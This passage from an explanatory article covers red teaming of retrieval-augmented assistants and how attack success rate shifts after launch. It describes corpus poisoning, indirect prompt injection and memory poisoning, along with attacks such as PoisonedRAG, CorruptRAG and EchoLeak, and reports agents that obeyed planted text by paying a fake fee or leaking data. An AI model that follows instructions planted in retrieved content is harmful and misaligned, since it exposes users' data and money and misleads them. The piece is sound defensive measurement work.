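# Continuous red teaming of live retrieval indexes: attack success rate before launch and over time

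## Retrieval indexes, planted documents and attack success rate

A retrieval index is a searchable store of document pieces that an AI assistant uses to answer questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the index for passages relevant to a user's question and passes them, along with the question, to a large language model, which writes the reply. Without retrieval, the model has only its training data, which stops at some date and seldom covers a company's private files. An index can supply newer and private documents, and its owner can add a page without retraining the model.

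Outsiders can often add pages to the index too. Corpus poisoning means placing a document in the index to change what the system retrieves, outputs or does. The owner can test how exposed the index is by planting harmless documents of the same kind and measuring the share that have the intended effect, called the attack success rate (ASR). Continuous red teaming repeats this test after launch, as new documents keep arriving.

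A hypothetical company sells household appliances. Its support assistant answers from an index of 50,000 documents: the company's own help pages, customer tickets, and pages crawled from suppliers' websites. This mixture of trusted and untrusted sources is common.

### From document to answer

Suppose a supplier edits its web page about a kettle. At the next crawl, the company's software fetches the page, strips out the menus and layout, and stores the text, a step called ingestion. A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, pieces of bounded length, because the index stores and returns chunks rather than whole documents. Chunks can be small. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tried sizes of 128, 256 and 512 characters in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are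 close together. The index stores each vector with its chunk.

Nothing more happens until a customer types a question. The software then embeds the question *q* as well and scores each chunk *c* by the similarity of the two vectors:

$$s(q,c) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(q),\, f(c)\big)$$

Here *f* is the embedding model, and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors or their dot product. (Some systems use one embedding model for questions and another for documents.) The search returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores; in most of the research *k* is five. Production systems typically add a reranker, a second model that takes the question with each candidate chunk and scores the pair more finely, and keep only the best few. Those chunks go into the language model's context with the customer's question and the company's standing instructions. The context is all the text the model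 receives before it generates the answer.

The company's engineers control the later stages, where they choose the chunk size, the embedding model, the reranker and the standing instructions. Outsiders control none of these, nor what other customers ask, but they can write some of the text before it is ingested. Only staff can write a help page, but any customer can write a ticket. The supplier's web team can change the supplier pages, as can anyone who breaks into the supplier's site, and the general public can add text if the crawler also copies reviews. Whatever they write passes through the same stages as everything else and, if no stage drops it, ends up in the same context as the company's own instructions.

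Researchers define the attacker similarly. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) assumes someone who can write to the corpus but not to the model's weights, the queries or the prompts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news posts and purpose-built websites as ways in, along with insiders for a private company database. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) adds customer feedback and network logs. Its attacker can also edit a planted document repeatedly, which is realistic wherever a system re-indexes its sources often. For example, a customer who can reopen a ticket and question the assistant can see how the answer has changed and try again.

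### What an attacker may want

Some attackers use knowledge poisoning to make the assistant state a false fact. For example, a supplier page might claim that the kettle has a ten-year warranty when the real term is two years. The attack works if the assistant repeats the ten-year figure, even though the page contains nothing resembling a command.

A planted document can also contain instructions for the model. Indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content the model reads, rather than typed by the user; the term comes from Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues' *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). To test for it harmlessly, the company could plant a ticket that tells the assistant to end its reply with a meaningless code word. The code word is a canary, a unique string or action that does no damage and shows that the model followed the planted instruction. Real attackers would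 ask for something harmful. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an AI agent that handles the email of a user who has mentioned a passport or social security number in a conversation. An incoming message tries to make the agent send those details to a stranger. The attack fails if the agent only summarises the message, as the user asked.

Finally, jamming means planting a document that blocks an answer. In a harmless test, one planted ticket would make the assistant reply that it has no information about delivery times, even though a help page gives them. Shafran and colleagues built such "blocker" documents, one per question, by trial and error against the system's replies. The documents blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions the system had previously answered, depending on the language model, the embedding model, the dataset and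 the kind of refusal targeted. Shafran and colleagues point out that a refusal is harder to catch than a wrong answer. Assistants often decline to answer, and a refusal contains no claim to check.

Researchers use these labels differently. Shafran and colleagues treat all RAG poisoning as a kind of indirect prompt injection, since the attacker always reaches the model through third-party text. Kumar and colleagues distinguish factual poisoning from instruction injection and from jamming. They use "jamming" to mean flooding the corpus with irrelevant passages, not planting a single blocker. For testing, it makes sense to sort attacks by aim, because each aim needs its own rule for success: a particular wrong answer, a canary, or a missing answer to a question the system could answer before.

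### Red teaming and the basic rate

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. A pre-deployment evaluation does this once, against one version of the model and one state of the index. A recurring test is repeated on a schedule or after a change, against the current model and index. Most academic measurements are one-off. Shafran and colleagues, for instance, assume that the language model, the system prompt and the number of retrieved documents seldom change, and leave systems that change more often to future work.

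Google describes something closer to a recurring test. Its automated red team generates malicious emails, revises them based on the target system's responses, and then measures the success rate over a varied set of invented conversations. Google applies the lessons to current and future versions of its systems and values the framework as a way to track security improvements. A test of a retrieval index must also consider whether a search would return the planted document, a question that does not arise in Google's test because the agent there is reading an email that the attacker controls.

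The unit of such testing is a probe: a planted document, a question that should bring it up, and a rule for judging success. The rate itself is a simple fraction:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attacks counted}}$$

The support assistant's owner tests it with 200 probes. If 24 of them succeed, the ASR is 24/200, or 12%. The rate also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose the assistant could not answer 40 of the 200 questions even before anyone planted a document. Shafran and colleagues exclude such questions from their jamming tests, which is reasonable because an attack cannot block an answer the system would not have given. Under that rule, the same 24 successes give an ASR of 24/160, or 15%. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which denominator was used, so the denominator should always appear next to the rate.

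### PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG

Much of today's testing follows the design of PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024). Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, each with its own database of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia or the web. From each set they drew 100 closed questions (questions with one short factual answer) and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. The attack succeeds when the system's reply contains the wrong answer. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of target questions, not by the number of planted texts.

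Zou and colleagues set two conditions for any planted text. The search has to return the text for the target question, and the language model has to give the attacker's answer when it has the text in its context. Because these conditions can conflict, they build each malicious text from two parts joined end to end, one for each condition.

In the basic version, the part for the search is the target question, copied word for word. This requires no knowledge of the embedding model, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also optimise the wording to raise the similarity score. The other part is a passage of around 30 words, written by a language model, that supports the wrong answer. The attacker tests it by giving a model that passage alone as context and asking the question. If the model doesn't give the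 wrong answer, the attacker generates another passage. Finding a passage that worked took between one and three attempts on average.

Five such texts per question, or about one in half a million in a database of 2.7 million, were enough for the attack to succeed on most targets. When PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the basic version of the attack succeeded on 97% of targets from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight language models in the study, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

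Planting the question or the supporting passage alone shows what each contributes to the attack. On Natural Questions, the question alone was retrieved into the context almost every time but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time, while the passage alone produced it 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the passage alone worked as well as the two combined, so the value of copying the question depends on the data. Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the basic version's texts were retrieved for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. An owner who monitors only the general quality of answers would probably not notice the attack.

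The headline figure of 99% needs some care because the system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker planted five. The planted texts therefore filled nearly the whole context and left the model little correct material to use. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts instead, about a tenth of them planted, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still a lot of wrong answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object mainly to this in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, because an attacker who must outnumber the correct texts has to plant several documents per question, which takes more effort and is easier to detect. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one document per question. The text again opens with the target question, then describes the correct answer as outdated and claims that newer information confirms the attacker's answer. This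 is meant to discredit the four genuine passages that will probably appear alongside it, and it requires the attacker to know the correct answer in advance. One variant fills in a fixed template. The other has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose, so that the false claim also affects related questions.

CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time when tested with four GPT models on 100 closed questions from each of the same three datasets. Zhang and colleagues also ran the basic PoisonedRAG attack, limited to one text, and it succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. Both attacks got their text into the context almost every time, so the gap comes from how the text affects the model's answer.

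The same study gives a practical reason to separate false facts from hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to screen texts for attacks. On Natural Questions, it caught 95% of the planted texts that contained an explicit instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. A company that tested its screening only with explicit instructions would greatly overestimate how well it works.

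All of these numbers come from pipelines that researchers built themselves, with public datasets and an attacker who knows the exact wording of the target question. PoisonedRAG's researchers also constructed its tests on a Wikipedia chatbot and an AI agent. *Confundo* (2026) criticizes such experiments for often using documents too short to need splitting, and Nie and colleagues found that older attacks lose most of their success after chunking and reranking.

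An attack's success rate can differ widely even between two research pipelines. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran both attacks with one planted document per question, as baselines for their own attack. PoisonedRAG scored between 22% and 46%. CorruptRAG scored 28% to 58% with the fixed template and 55% to 77% with the rewritten prose, well below what Zhang and colleagues had reported. Lu and colleagues used much smaller language models, a different embedding model, a different judge, and small samples of the databases (as few as 115 clean passages for Natural Questions). Any of these could account for the difference, and with single runs of 100 questions, some of it may be chance. A published rate, whether 97% or 47%, is therefore not a reliable estimate for the support assistant's 50,000 documents, and its owner has to measure the rate on that index.

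## Why a result from before launch stops holding

If the appliance company measures its 12% attack success rate in the week before launch, that figure applies only to the documents, software configuration and attacks used in that test. After launch, customers and suppliers add documents, engineers change the software, and attackers learn new techniques. Any one of these changes can raise or lower the rate.

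### New documents and dormant ones

Suppose *k*, the number of chunks the search returns, is five, and a customer asks how to descale a kettle. The five best genuine chunks score 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78. A planted ticket scores 0.74 and comes sixth, so the model doesn't receive it. If the company then deletes an old help page that supplied one of the five, the ticket moves up to fifth place and the model receives it, even though nobody has edited the ticket.

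In general, a planted chunk *p* gets into the context for question *q* when

$$s(q,p) > s_k(q)$$

where $s_k(q)$ is the *k*-th highest score among all the other chunks. New genuine documents can raise this threshold but never lower it, and deletions can lower it but never raise it. (Approximate search and rerankers make the rule looser in practice.) A company that tests a half-filled index before launch may therefore measure a higher rate than the same probes would give a year later.

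The other chunks in the context also affect whether the model accepts the planted one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), by the security company Zscaler, describes a live website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the page presented it as the authoritative DeBank address. Zscaler tested which addresses 26 language models would trust. When the context included the real DeBank site, no model accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the context held other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. These are only two errors, but a support assistant can also lose a genuine page when someone clears out old help articles.

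Competing attackers can also change the outcome. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for injection in résumé screening, cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when few candidates used it but stopped working once many did.

A planted document can also go unnoticed until someone asks a question that retrieves it. For example, a supplier's page might make a false claim about a coffee machine that the company will not sell until spring. No customer asks about the machine during the winter, so the search never returns the page and the assistant's answers look normal. In the first week of sales, hundreds of customers ask about the machine, and the search can then return the page.

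Many hostile documents are old enough to have entered an index before its pre-launch tests. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of those pages, and 65.8% of the copies already contained an injection. A company that built its index in late 2024 could have ingested those pages before it began testing. The figure overstates how long injections last in general, because the sample excludes every page whose owner had removed the injection by October 2025.

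### How often hostile documents appear

Google's threat intelligence teams also searched Common Crawl, and Google published the results in April 2026. Each monthly snapshot holds two to three billion pages. The teams began by matching well-known phrasings of injections, but most of the matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Software has difficulty telling such material from an attack. For example, a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on injections in live web pages opens with an instruction to AI agents not to obey the examples that follow. Google therefore used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the classifications.

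The remaining injections were mostly unsophisticated. Some site owners tried to change a chatbot's tone as a prank, some promoted their own business, and others tried to keep AI crawlers away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individuals. Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. The teams repeated the scan on other snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

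Google gave no case counts for the 32% rise. It could be a rise from 2,500 cases to 3,300, or from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance. The scan also missed most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. The scan could also miss injections with unusual wording, and it couldn't detect false facts, such as the wrong warranty for a kettle, because they contain no telltale phrase to match.

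Job applications give a longer record of documents whose writers want something from the reader. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ. Its detector first used rules to find text a person could not see, such as white letters on a white page or letters one point high. A language model then judged whether the writer had hidden it to manipulate the screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%, and a manual check of a sample suggested that 86% of the flags were correct.

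More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no command to the model. Their writers had hidden text containing lists of skills, invented experience or copied job requirements. Two existing detectors that look for explicit instructions found only 5% and 7% of a set of confirmed cases. A similar screen had also missed most of CorruptRAG's texts.

In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In a second dataset, which starts in July 2024, the share fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of such résumés per month grew because more people were applying. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that applicants had become more cautious as employers learned to look for hidden text. They did not test whether the hidden text changed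 any hiring decisions.

### Changes to the system

Engineers could change the attack success rate by changing the software, such as the chunk size, even if no documents were added or removed. Suppose the splitter cuts text every 512 characters, and a planted sentence of 100 characters shares its chunk with an ordinary complaint about a late delivery. The chunk's vector mostly reflects the complaint, so a question about warranties does not retrieve it. If the engineers later re-split the index into chunks of 128 characters, the planted sentence fills most of its chunk, and the chunk's vector moves closer to the warranty question. The same change could cut another planted passage in half and disable it.

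A new embedding model changes every score at once, because the software must recompute every vector. A planted chunk that had ranked fortieth for a question may then rank third. An engineer who removes a reranker to speed up replies may also bring back some older attacks that it had been stopping.

A small edit to the model's standing instructions can make an attack more likely to succeed. If customers complain that the assistant quotes last year's prices, an engineer might tell the model to prefer the most recent information. CorruptRAG's planted texts claim to have the latest information, so the new instruction could lead the model to favor them. A new data source can also change who can write to the index. Adding product reviews, for example, would let reviewers put text into it.

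Khodayari and colleagues measured how the format of ingested text affects whether models follow injected instructions. They took 100 injections from real pages, gave each page to 13 language models in four formats, and asked for a summary. They checked all 5,200 replies by hand. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML, the code that describes a page's layout. Many of the injections were in hidden parts of the page. HTML keeps the signs that this text was hidden, but in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

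Part of that gap comes from errors, because the HTML was too long for some models and 20.3% of the HTML runs failed. But excluding those runs would raise the HTML figure only to about 1.4%. The support assistant's index stores plain text, the most vulnerable format in the experiment. A company that switched from HTML to plain text to save space could see its attack success rate rise without adding any documents to the index.

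Swapping the language model can also make an earlier result out of date. On plain text, Khodayari and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 8.0% against small models and between 2.4% and 3.4% against the other model groups, so a company that moves to a smaller model to cut costs might double or triple its rate. Results also differed between individual models when Zscaler tested 26 of them in a sandbox, using an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit. Hidden text on a fake documentation page told AI agents that a $3 licence would fix a software error. The agent paid when running on four of the models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

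Both experiments gave the model the hostile page directly, so they measure how the model reacts to the text but not whether a search would have found the page. Zscaler's agent was also easier to steal from than most, because it had no spending limit or approval step, either of which might have stopped the payment.

### What attackers learn

A test before launch can include only the attacks that its designers know about or can invent at the time. After launch, some attackers use the assistant's replies to revise their documents, which is called an adaptive attack. Others copy new techniques that researchers publish every month, including ones that did not exist when the assistant passed its launch test.

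Copying is already common on the web. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers to their Common Crawl data and confirmed 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026, describes ten live websites with instructions for AI systems. One set of instructions was meant to trigger a $5,000 PayPal transfer, another to delete what looked like a backup folder, and a third to obtain a secret access key. Others were meant to block a summary or send readers to a particular site.

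Sewani believes that several of the sites share a template or toolkit. One injection seemed too harmless to be an attack, and he suggests that somebody may be using it to find out which AI systems obey before trying anything worse, though this is a guess based on a single page. He found the sites by searching for a few trigger phrases, and he does not report how many pages he searched or give evidence that any assistant obeyed.

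Attackers so far lag well behind published research. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no résumé with text that an algorithm had optimised against a model. All the hidden text was readable English that anyone could type. Google says attacks have been unsophisticated because injections used to be difficult and AI systems that fell for them often failed to carry out the malicious action. It expects both obstacles to shrink as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their own work. That is a forecast, but attackers could improve a great deal just by adopting published techniques. Writing about its Workspace office software, Google says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

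### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack on a production assistant through retrieval is EchoLeak, which security researchers at Aim Labs found in January 2025. It could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

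The attacker, outside the organisation, sends an employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to stop injections before they reached the model, but it missed this email because the instructions read as if they were for the human recipient. The email stays in the mailbox. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and the search returns part of the email along with genuine company documents. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information from its context and puts it into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser loads the image without a click, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

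The attacker cannot know which question the employee will ask. Ravia explains that a short email becomes a single vector, close to only a few possible questions, while a long one becomes many chunks. If the chunks cover different workplace subjects, many more questions will retrieve one of them. In Aim Labs' demonstration, this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics, even though the researchers did not know which embedding model Microsoft used. Ravia reports that the attack worked but gives no success rate, and Aim Labs' parent company sold protection against such attacks.

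*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and that Aim Labs published the attack on June 11. Microsoft had found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Customers did not have to do anything to get the fix, so an organisation that ran the same test email in April and in June could have seen the attack succeed and then fail without changing any settings. Vendors can also make a system less secure without customers noticing.

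### Stored memory

Some assistants save notes from conversations and search them in later ones. This memory has the same problem, because a note can come from a planted document. Suppose a customer asks about a kettle and the search returns the supplier page with the false ten-year warranty. The assistant gives the wrong answer and saves a note that this customer's kettle is under warranty until 2036. A week later the company finds the false page and deletes it from the index, but the note remains. When the customer asks about a repair the following year, the software retrieves the note, and the model cannot tell that it came from a supplier's page and not from the company's own records.

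Memory poisoning means getting false information or a hidden instruction into such a store. It can do more damage if many users share the memory, since one customer's conversation then affects the others. Zscaler warns that an agent browsing the web may similarly mistake a malicious site for a genuine one and carry its contents into a retrieval index. A launch test will usually miss all this because it starts with an empty memory. To measure the risk, the company needs to run one conversation in which the assistant saves the note and a later one in which the note could do harm.

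### From the web to a particular index

None of this field evidence shows that the support assistant's own ASR has risen above 12%. If 32% more people attack with the same techniques, the ASR stays the same and the number of successful attacks rises by 32%. The company has reason to care about both numbers, but only its own tests can measure the ASR.

Injections on the web may also never reach the index. Khodayari and colleagues found them on roughly one page in 124,000, so a company that ingested 50,000 random web pages would expect fewer than one page with an injection. But real crawls are not random. The 9,676 pages with injections came from only 285 hosts, an average of about 34 each, so a company whose supplier is one of those hosts could ingest dozens while most companies ingest none. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections on those pages were in HTTP headers, the technical information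 a server sends with a page. An ingestion step that stores only the page's text discards these injections.

Even counting only résumés with an explicit instruction, the rate was about one in 1,400 (around 140 of 196,682), nearly 90 times the rate on the web. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different detectors. But a higher rate among résumés makes sense, because applicants know who will process their résumés and have something to gain. Customers who write support tickets are in a similar position, although neither study looked at tickets.

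Even when the hostile page was already in front of the model, the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment worked at most 8.0% of the time for any group of models and format. PoisonedRAG reported far higher rates, but it used texts that were each written for one known question. Most people who put injections on websites have no such target and want to confuse crawlers or protect their content. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to extract secrets. For the appliance company, one determined customer who writes tickets about warranties could matter more than a thousand of these pages.

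The case for testing again depends on how much the index, the software and the known attack techniques have changed since the last test, not on whether attacks have increased across the web. The company can check its own records for changes to the index and the software.

### Closed and open indexes

Some systems change so little that a launch result remains useful for a long time. The appliance company might build a second assistant for its repair technicians, which answers only from 2,000 service manuals. Two engineers approve every edit, about 20 manuals change each month, and the company runs a fixed version of the language model on its own computers. After six months, at most 6% of the manuals have changed. Outsiders cannot add a document or see the assistant's replies, so they have little opportunity to learn how to attack it. The launch result is still a fair guide until the engineers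 change the software, and they know when they do.

If the customer assistant takes in 3,000 tickets a month, then after six months 18,000 of its 68,000 documents are new. Strangers wrote this material, more than a quarter of the index, after the company ran its launch test, and some of them have had six months to study the assistant's replies.

Whether an index is "closed" should depend on who can write to it, not who can query it. Only employees could query Copilot, but anyone with an email address could supply text for it to read. Curated collections can also take in outside text indirectly, for example when an engineer pastes a supplier's safety notice into a manual without reading it closely. Requiring approval doesn't protect against an insider, or against a document planted before the approvals began.

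Most companies have a mixture, and the open part of a mixed index determines how soon the launch result stops holding. The software ranks tickets alongside help pages for every question, so a new ticket can displace a carefully reviewed page even on a subject where staff have changed nothing for years. The company can limit this by having the software search only staff-written pages for some questions, such as those about warranty terms. The launch result for those questions will then last nearly as long as it does for the technicians' assistant, provided that the filter works and nobody removes it.

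## Choosing what the rate measures

The appliance company wants to know whether its support assistant has become easier to attack since launch. Suppose the launch test gave an ASR of 12% and a test six months later gives 9%. The index may have become safer, or the second team may have asked different questions, given each attack fewer tries, or left out documents that the first team counted. To rule out these differences in testing, the company needs a written definition of what the rate measures.

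### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial live for three years, that is a fact about those patients. Doctors care about it because it estimates the survival rate in a larger population, and they need to know which population and how many years. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

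The estimand of an ASR depends on the success criteria, which define the replies that count as a successful attack. It also depends on the distribution of attack goals, meaning what attackers try to achieve and how often each goal comes up. Finally, it depends on the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues work this out for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, but the same reasoning applies to a retrieval index. One goal might be to make the assistant promise a ten-year warranty when a customer asks about the kettle. The rate at date *t* then estimates

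$$\alpha_t = \Pr_{g \sim D}\big[\, s(R_t, g) = 1 \,\big]$$

where *g* is a goal drawn from the distribution *D*, $R_t$ is the system's reply at date *t* to an attack with that goal under the stated conditions, and *s* equals 1 if the reply meets the success criteria. The company's 200 probes are a sample of goals. Its judge, the rule, model or person that decides whether a probe succeeded, is a practical substitute for *s*.

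Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. A larger sample does not help meet either one. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would fail this requirement. The second, measurement validity, is that each test actually measures its estimand.

### Comparing two dates

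When a company compares attack success rates from two dates, the index, the software and the language model can all differ, because the company is testing them. The success criteria, the attacker's goals and the attacker's conditions have to stay the same. If the launch team copied the customer's exact question into every planted document and the later team wrote its documents without knowing the question, the company can learn little about the index from the difference between the two rates.

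Running an identical test twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of evaluators who rerun a benchmark on a new version of a system, unaware that its developers trained it on the benchmark. Similarly, if the support assistant's spam filter learned the wording of the company's test tickets, the rate would fall, but the filter might stop no other attack. If the supplier really extended the kettle's warranty to ten years, the assistant would be right to say "ten years", but an old success rule would still count the reply as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related fault in a published set of jailbreak tests. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one would clearly have done so if the model had complied. The judge's error rate can also differ between dates, which would change the ASR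 even if the true rate stayed the same.

Sometimes the company must change the procedure to keep measuring the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test for toxic speech in Canada needs both English and French versions. Similarly, if the support assistant starts answering in German, the company needs to add German probes.

None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a tester finds one ticket that makes the assistant reveal another customer's address, the company should fix the problem whatever the ASR is.

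### Four stages

To succeed, a planted document has to get through ingestion (where a spam filter may reject it), the search and the reranker, and then change the assistant's answer or action as the attacker intended. The launch test's 12% could break down like this:

| Stage | Documents remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Accepted at ingestion | 180 | 90% |
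| Returned by the search | 90 | 50% |
| Kept by the reranker | 60 | 67% |
| Effective | 24 | 40% |

The retrieval rate is the share of planted documents that reach the model's context, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The influence rate is the share of those 60 that have the intended effect, or 40%. Multiplying the two gives the end-to-end ASR:

$$\frac{60}{200} \times \frac{24}{60} = \frac{24}{200} = 12\%$$

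The documentation of *raginject*, an open-source tool that can plant test documents in an index, contains a similar example. The search retrieved 19 of 52 planted documents (37%), and the model followed the instructions in 11 of those 19. The attack success rate for this run is therefore 58% if it counts only retrieved documents, or 21% if it counts all planted documents.

The main score in *raginject* is the share of attacks that the system blocked, excluding documents that the search did not retrieve. In the example, that would be 8 of 19, or 42%. According to the documentation, a defence that no attack has reached has not been shown to work, which is a good reason to leave those documents out when judging the model. But the company also wants to know how likely a planted ticket is to do harm, and for that the 33 documents that never reached the model are failed attacks and belong in the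 denominator.

The end-to-end rate can fall while the influence rate rises. Suppose the company's engineers install a stricter reranker and repeat the test with the same 200 probes. Only 30 planted documents reach the model, and 18 of them succeed. The end-to-end ASR falls from 12% to 9%, but the influence rate rises from 40% to 60%.

One possible reason is that the model now follows planted text more readily, perhaps because someone edited its standing instructions in the same month. The reranker would be masking this change. If the engineers later removed the reranker to speed up replies, 60 planted documents would reach the model again. At an influence rate of 60%, 36 would succeed, and the ASR would rise to 18%.

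The influence rate may also have changed because the reranker dropped the weaker documents and kept the persuasive ones, while the model's behaviour stayed the same. The company can check how the 30 surviving documents did in the first test. If 18 of them succeeded then too, the reranker's selection explains the entire change. If only 12 did, the model has probably become easier to mislead. Engineers can also remove the effect of ranking by putting all 200 documents straight into the model's context on both dates.

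### Chunking and reranking in published attacks

Nie and colleagues measured how much the later retrieval stages matter. They ran several attacks on the three question sets that PoisonedRAG used, with six language models. They compared a pipeline that had only a search and a language model with one that also split documents into chunks and reranked the results.

On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 88.20% of the time in the simple pipeline and 13.25% in the full one. The success rate of Joint-GCG, a more elaborate attack that targets the retriever and the language model together, fell from 94.33% to 32.16%. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for chunking and reranking. It succeeded 92.81% of the time in the simple pipeline and 92.19% in the full one.

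Chunking and reranking would appear to stop most attacks if the owner tested only with PoisonedRAG, but almost none if the owner used the newer attack. A retrieval rate therefore applies to a particular index under a particular kind of attack, and a low rate may not hold against a different kind.

Chunk size had a smaller effect on the new attack. When the embedding model processed each chunk separately, the attack succeeded roughly 80% to 86% of the time with chunks of 128 characters and 88% to 94% with chunks of 512. With the smaller chunks, the success rate fell to between 70% and 77% when the embedding model read the whole document before the software split it.

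The exact percentages may be unreliable. Nie and colleagues report that, with chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. That is surprisingly low, because the original PoisonedRAG texts were only about 30 words long and began with the question. The study may have used longer documents, which would exaggerate the drop. Its text and tables also differ by as much as 30 percentage points on how much each component of the new attack contributes. But the difference between the old attacks and the new one is large and appears with all six models.

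### What the attacker knows

Some researchers measure retrieval alone. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 623 queries from two public collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents. They planted five documents for each query and measured "exposure", the share of queries for which at least one of the five reached the top ten results. Exposure differs from a retrieval rate because it counts queries rather than documents.

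When the planted documents contained the full query, exposure with a pretrained embedding model was 100% in both collections. Adding the text of an injected instruction lowered exposure to 98.8% in one collection and left it at 100% in the other. With a hybrid of keyword search and an older kind of semantic search, a single planted document gave an exposure of 100% in one collection and 88.9% in the other.

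An attacker who knows only part of a query can still succeed. For each of 162 long queries, Sung and colleagues gave the attacker two randomly chosen words, on average about a fifth of the query's meaningful words. Exposure was 39.5% with two words and 89.5% with four. Someone attacking the support assistant won't know customers' exact questions but could easily guess "kettle" and "warranty".

The documentation of *raginject* describes a similar effect in a collection of 3,914 pages. A copy of a relevant page with an injected instruction reached the top four results about half the time. When the text began with the question, the copy reached the top four in all 12 tries. The documentation calls this the worst case, because it assumes the attacker knows the question, and distinguishes it from the rate at which a planted copy would naturally appear. It also warns that almost any document can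 reach the top few results in a collection of a few dozen. A test on a small sample of the company's 50,000 documents would therefore probably overstate the retrieval rate.

Not every reranker keeps planted documents out. When Sung and colleagues tried one that favours variety among the results, exposure with the hybrid search stayed at 100% in one collection and 91.0% in the other, although overall result quality improved slightly. A filter that rejected documents containing nearly all the query's words removed the planted documents that copied the full query. But in the collection with shorter queries, it also halved a standard measure of search quality when there was no attack.

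The genuine documents that remain in the results also matter. In the larger collection, the hybrid search returned a relevant genuine document alongside the planted ones for 54.7% of attacked queries. For the other 45.3%, the top ten contained planted documents but none the benchmark had marked as relevant. A language model may be easier to mislead in the second case. Sung and colleagues did not test this because their study includes no language model. They warn against treating exposure as attack success or as an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

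The company also has to decide how many documents to plant at once. When Sung and colleagues added the planted documents for every query to the same collection, the documents competed with one another. In the most crowded case, one search method returned a planted document for 96.6% of queries, but it returned one written for that query only 80.5% of the time. Two hundred probes among 50,000 documents would cause much less crowding, except where several of them target the same question.

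### A conditional denominator

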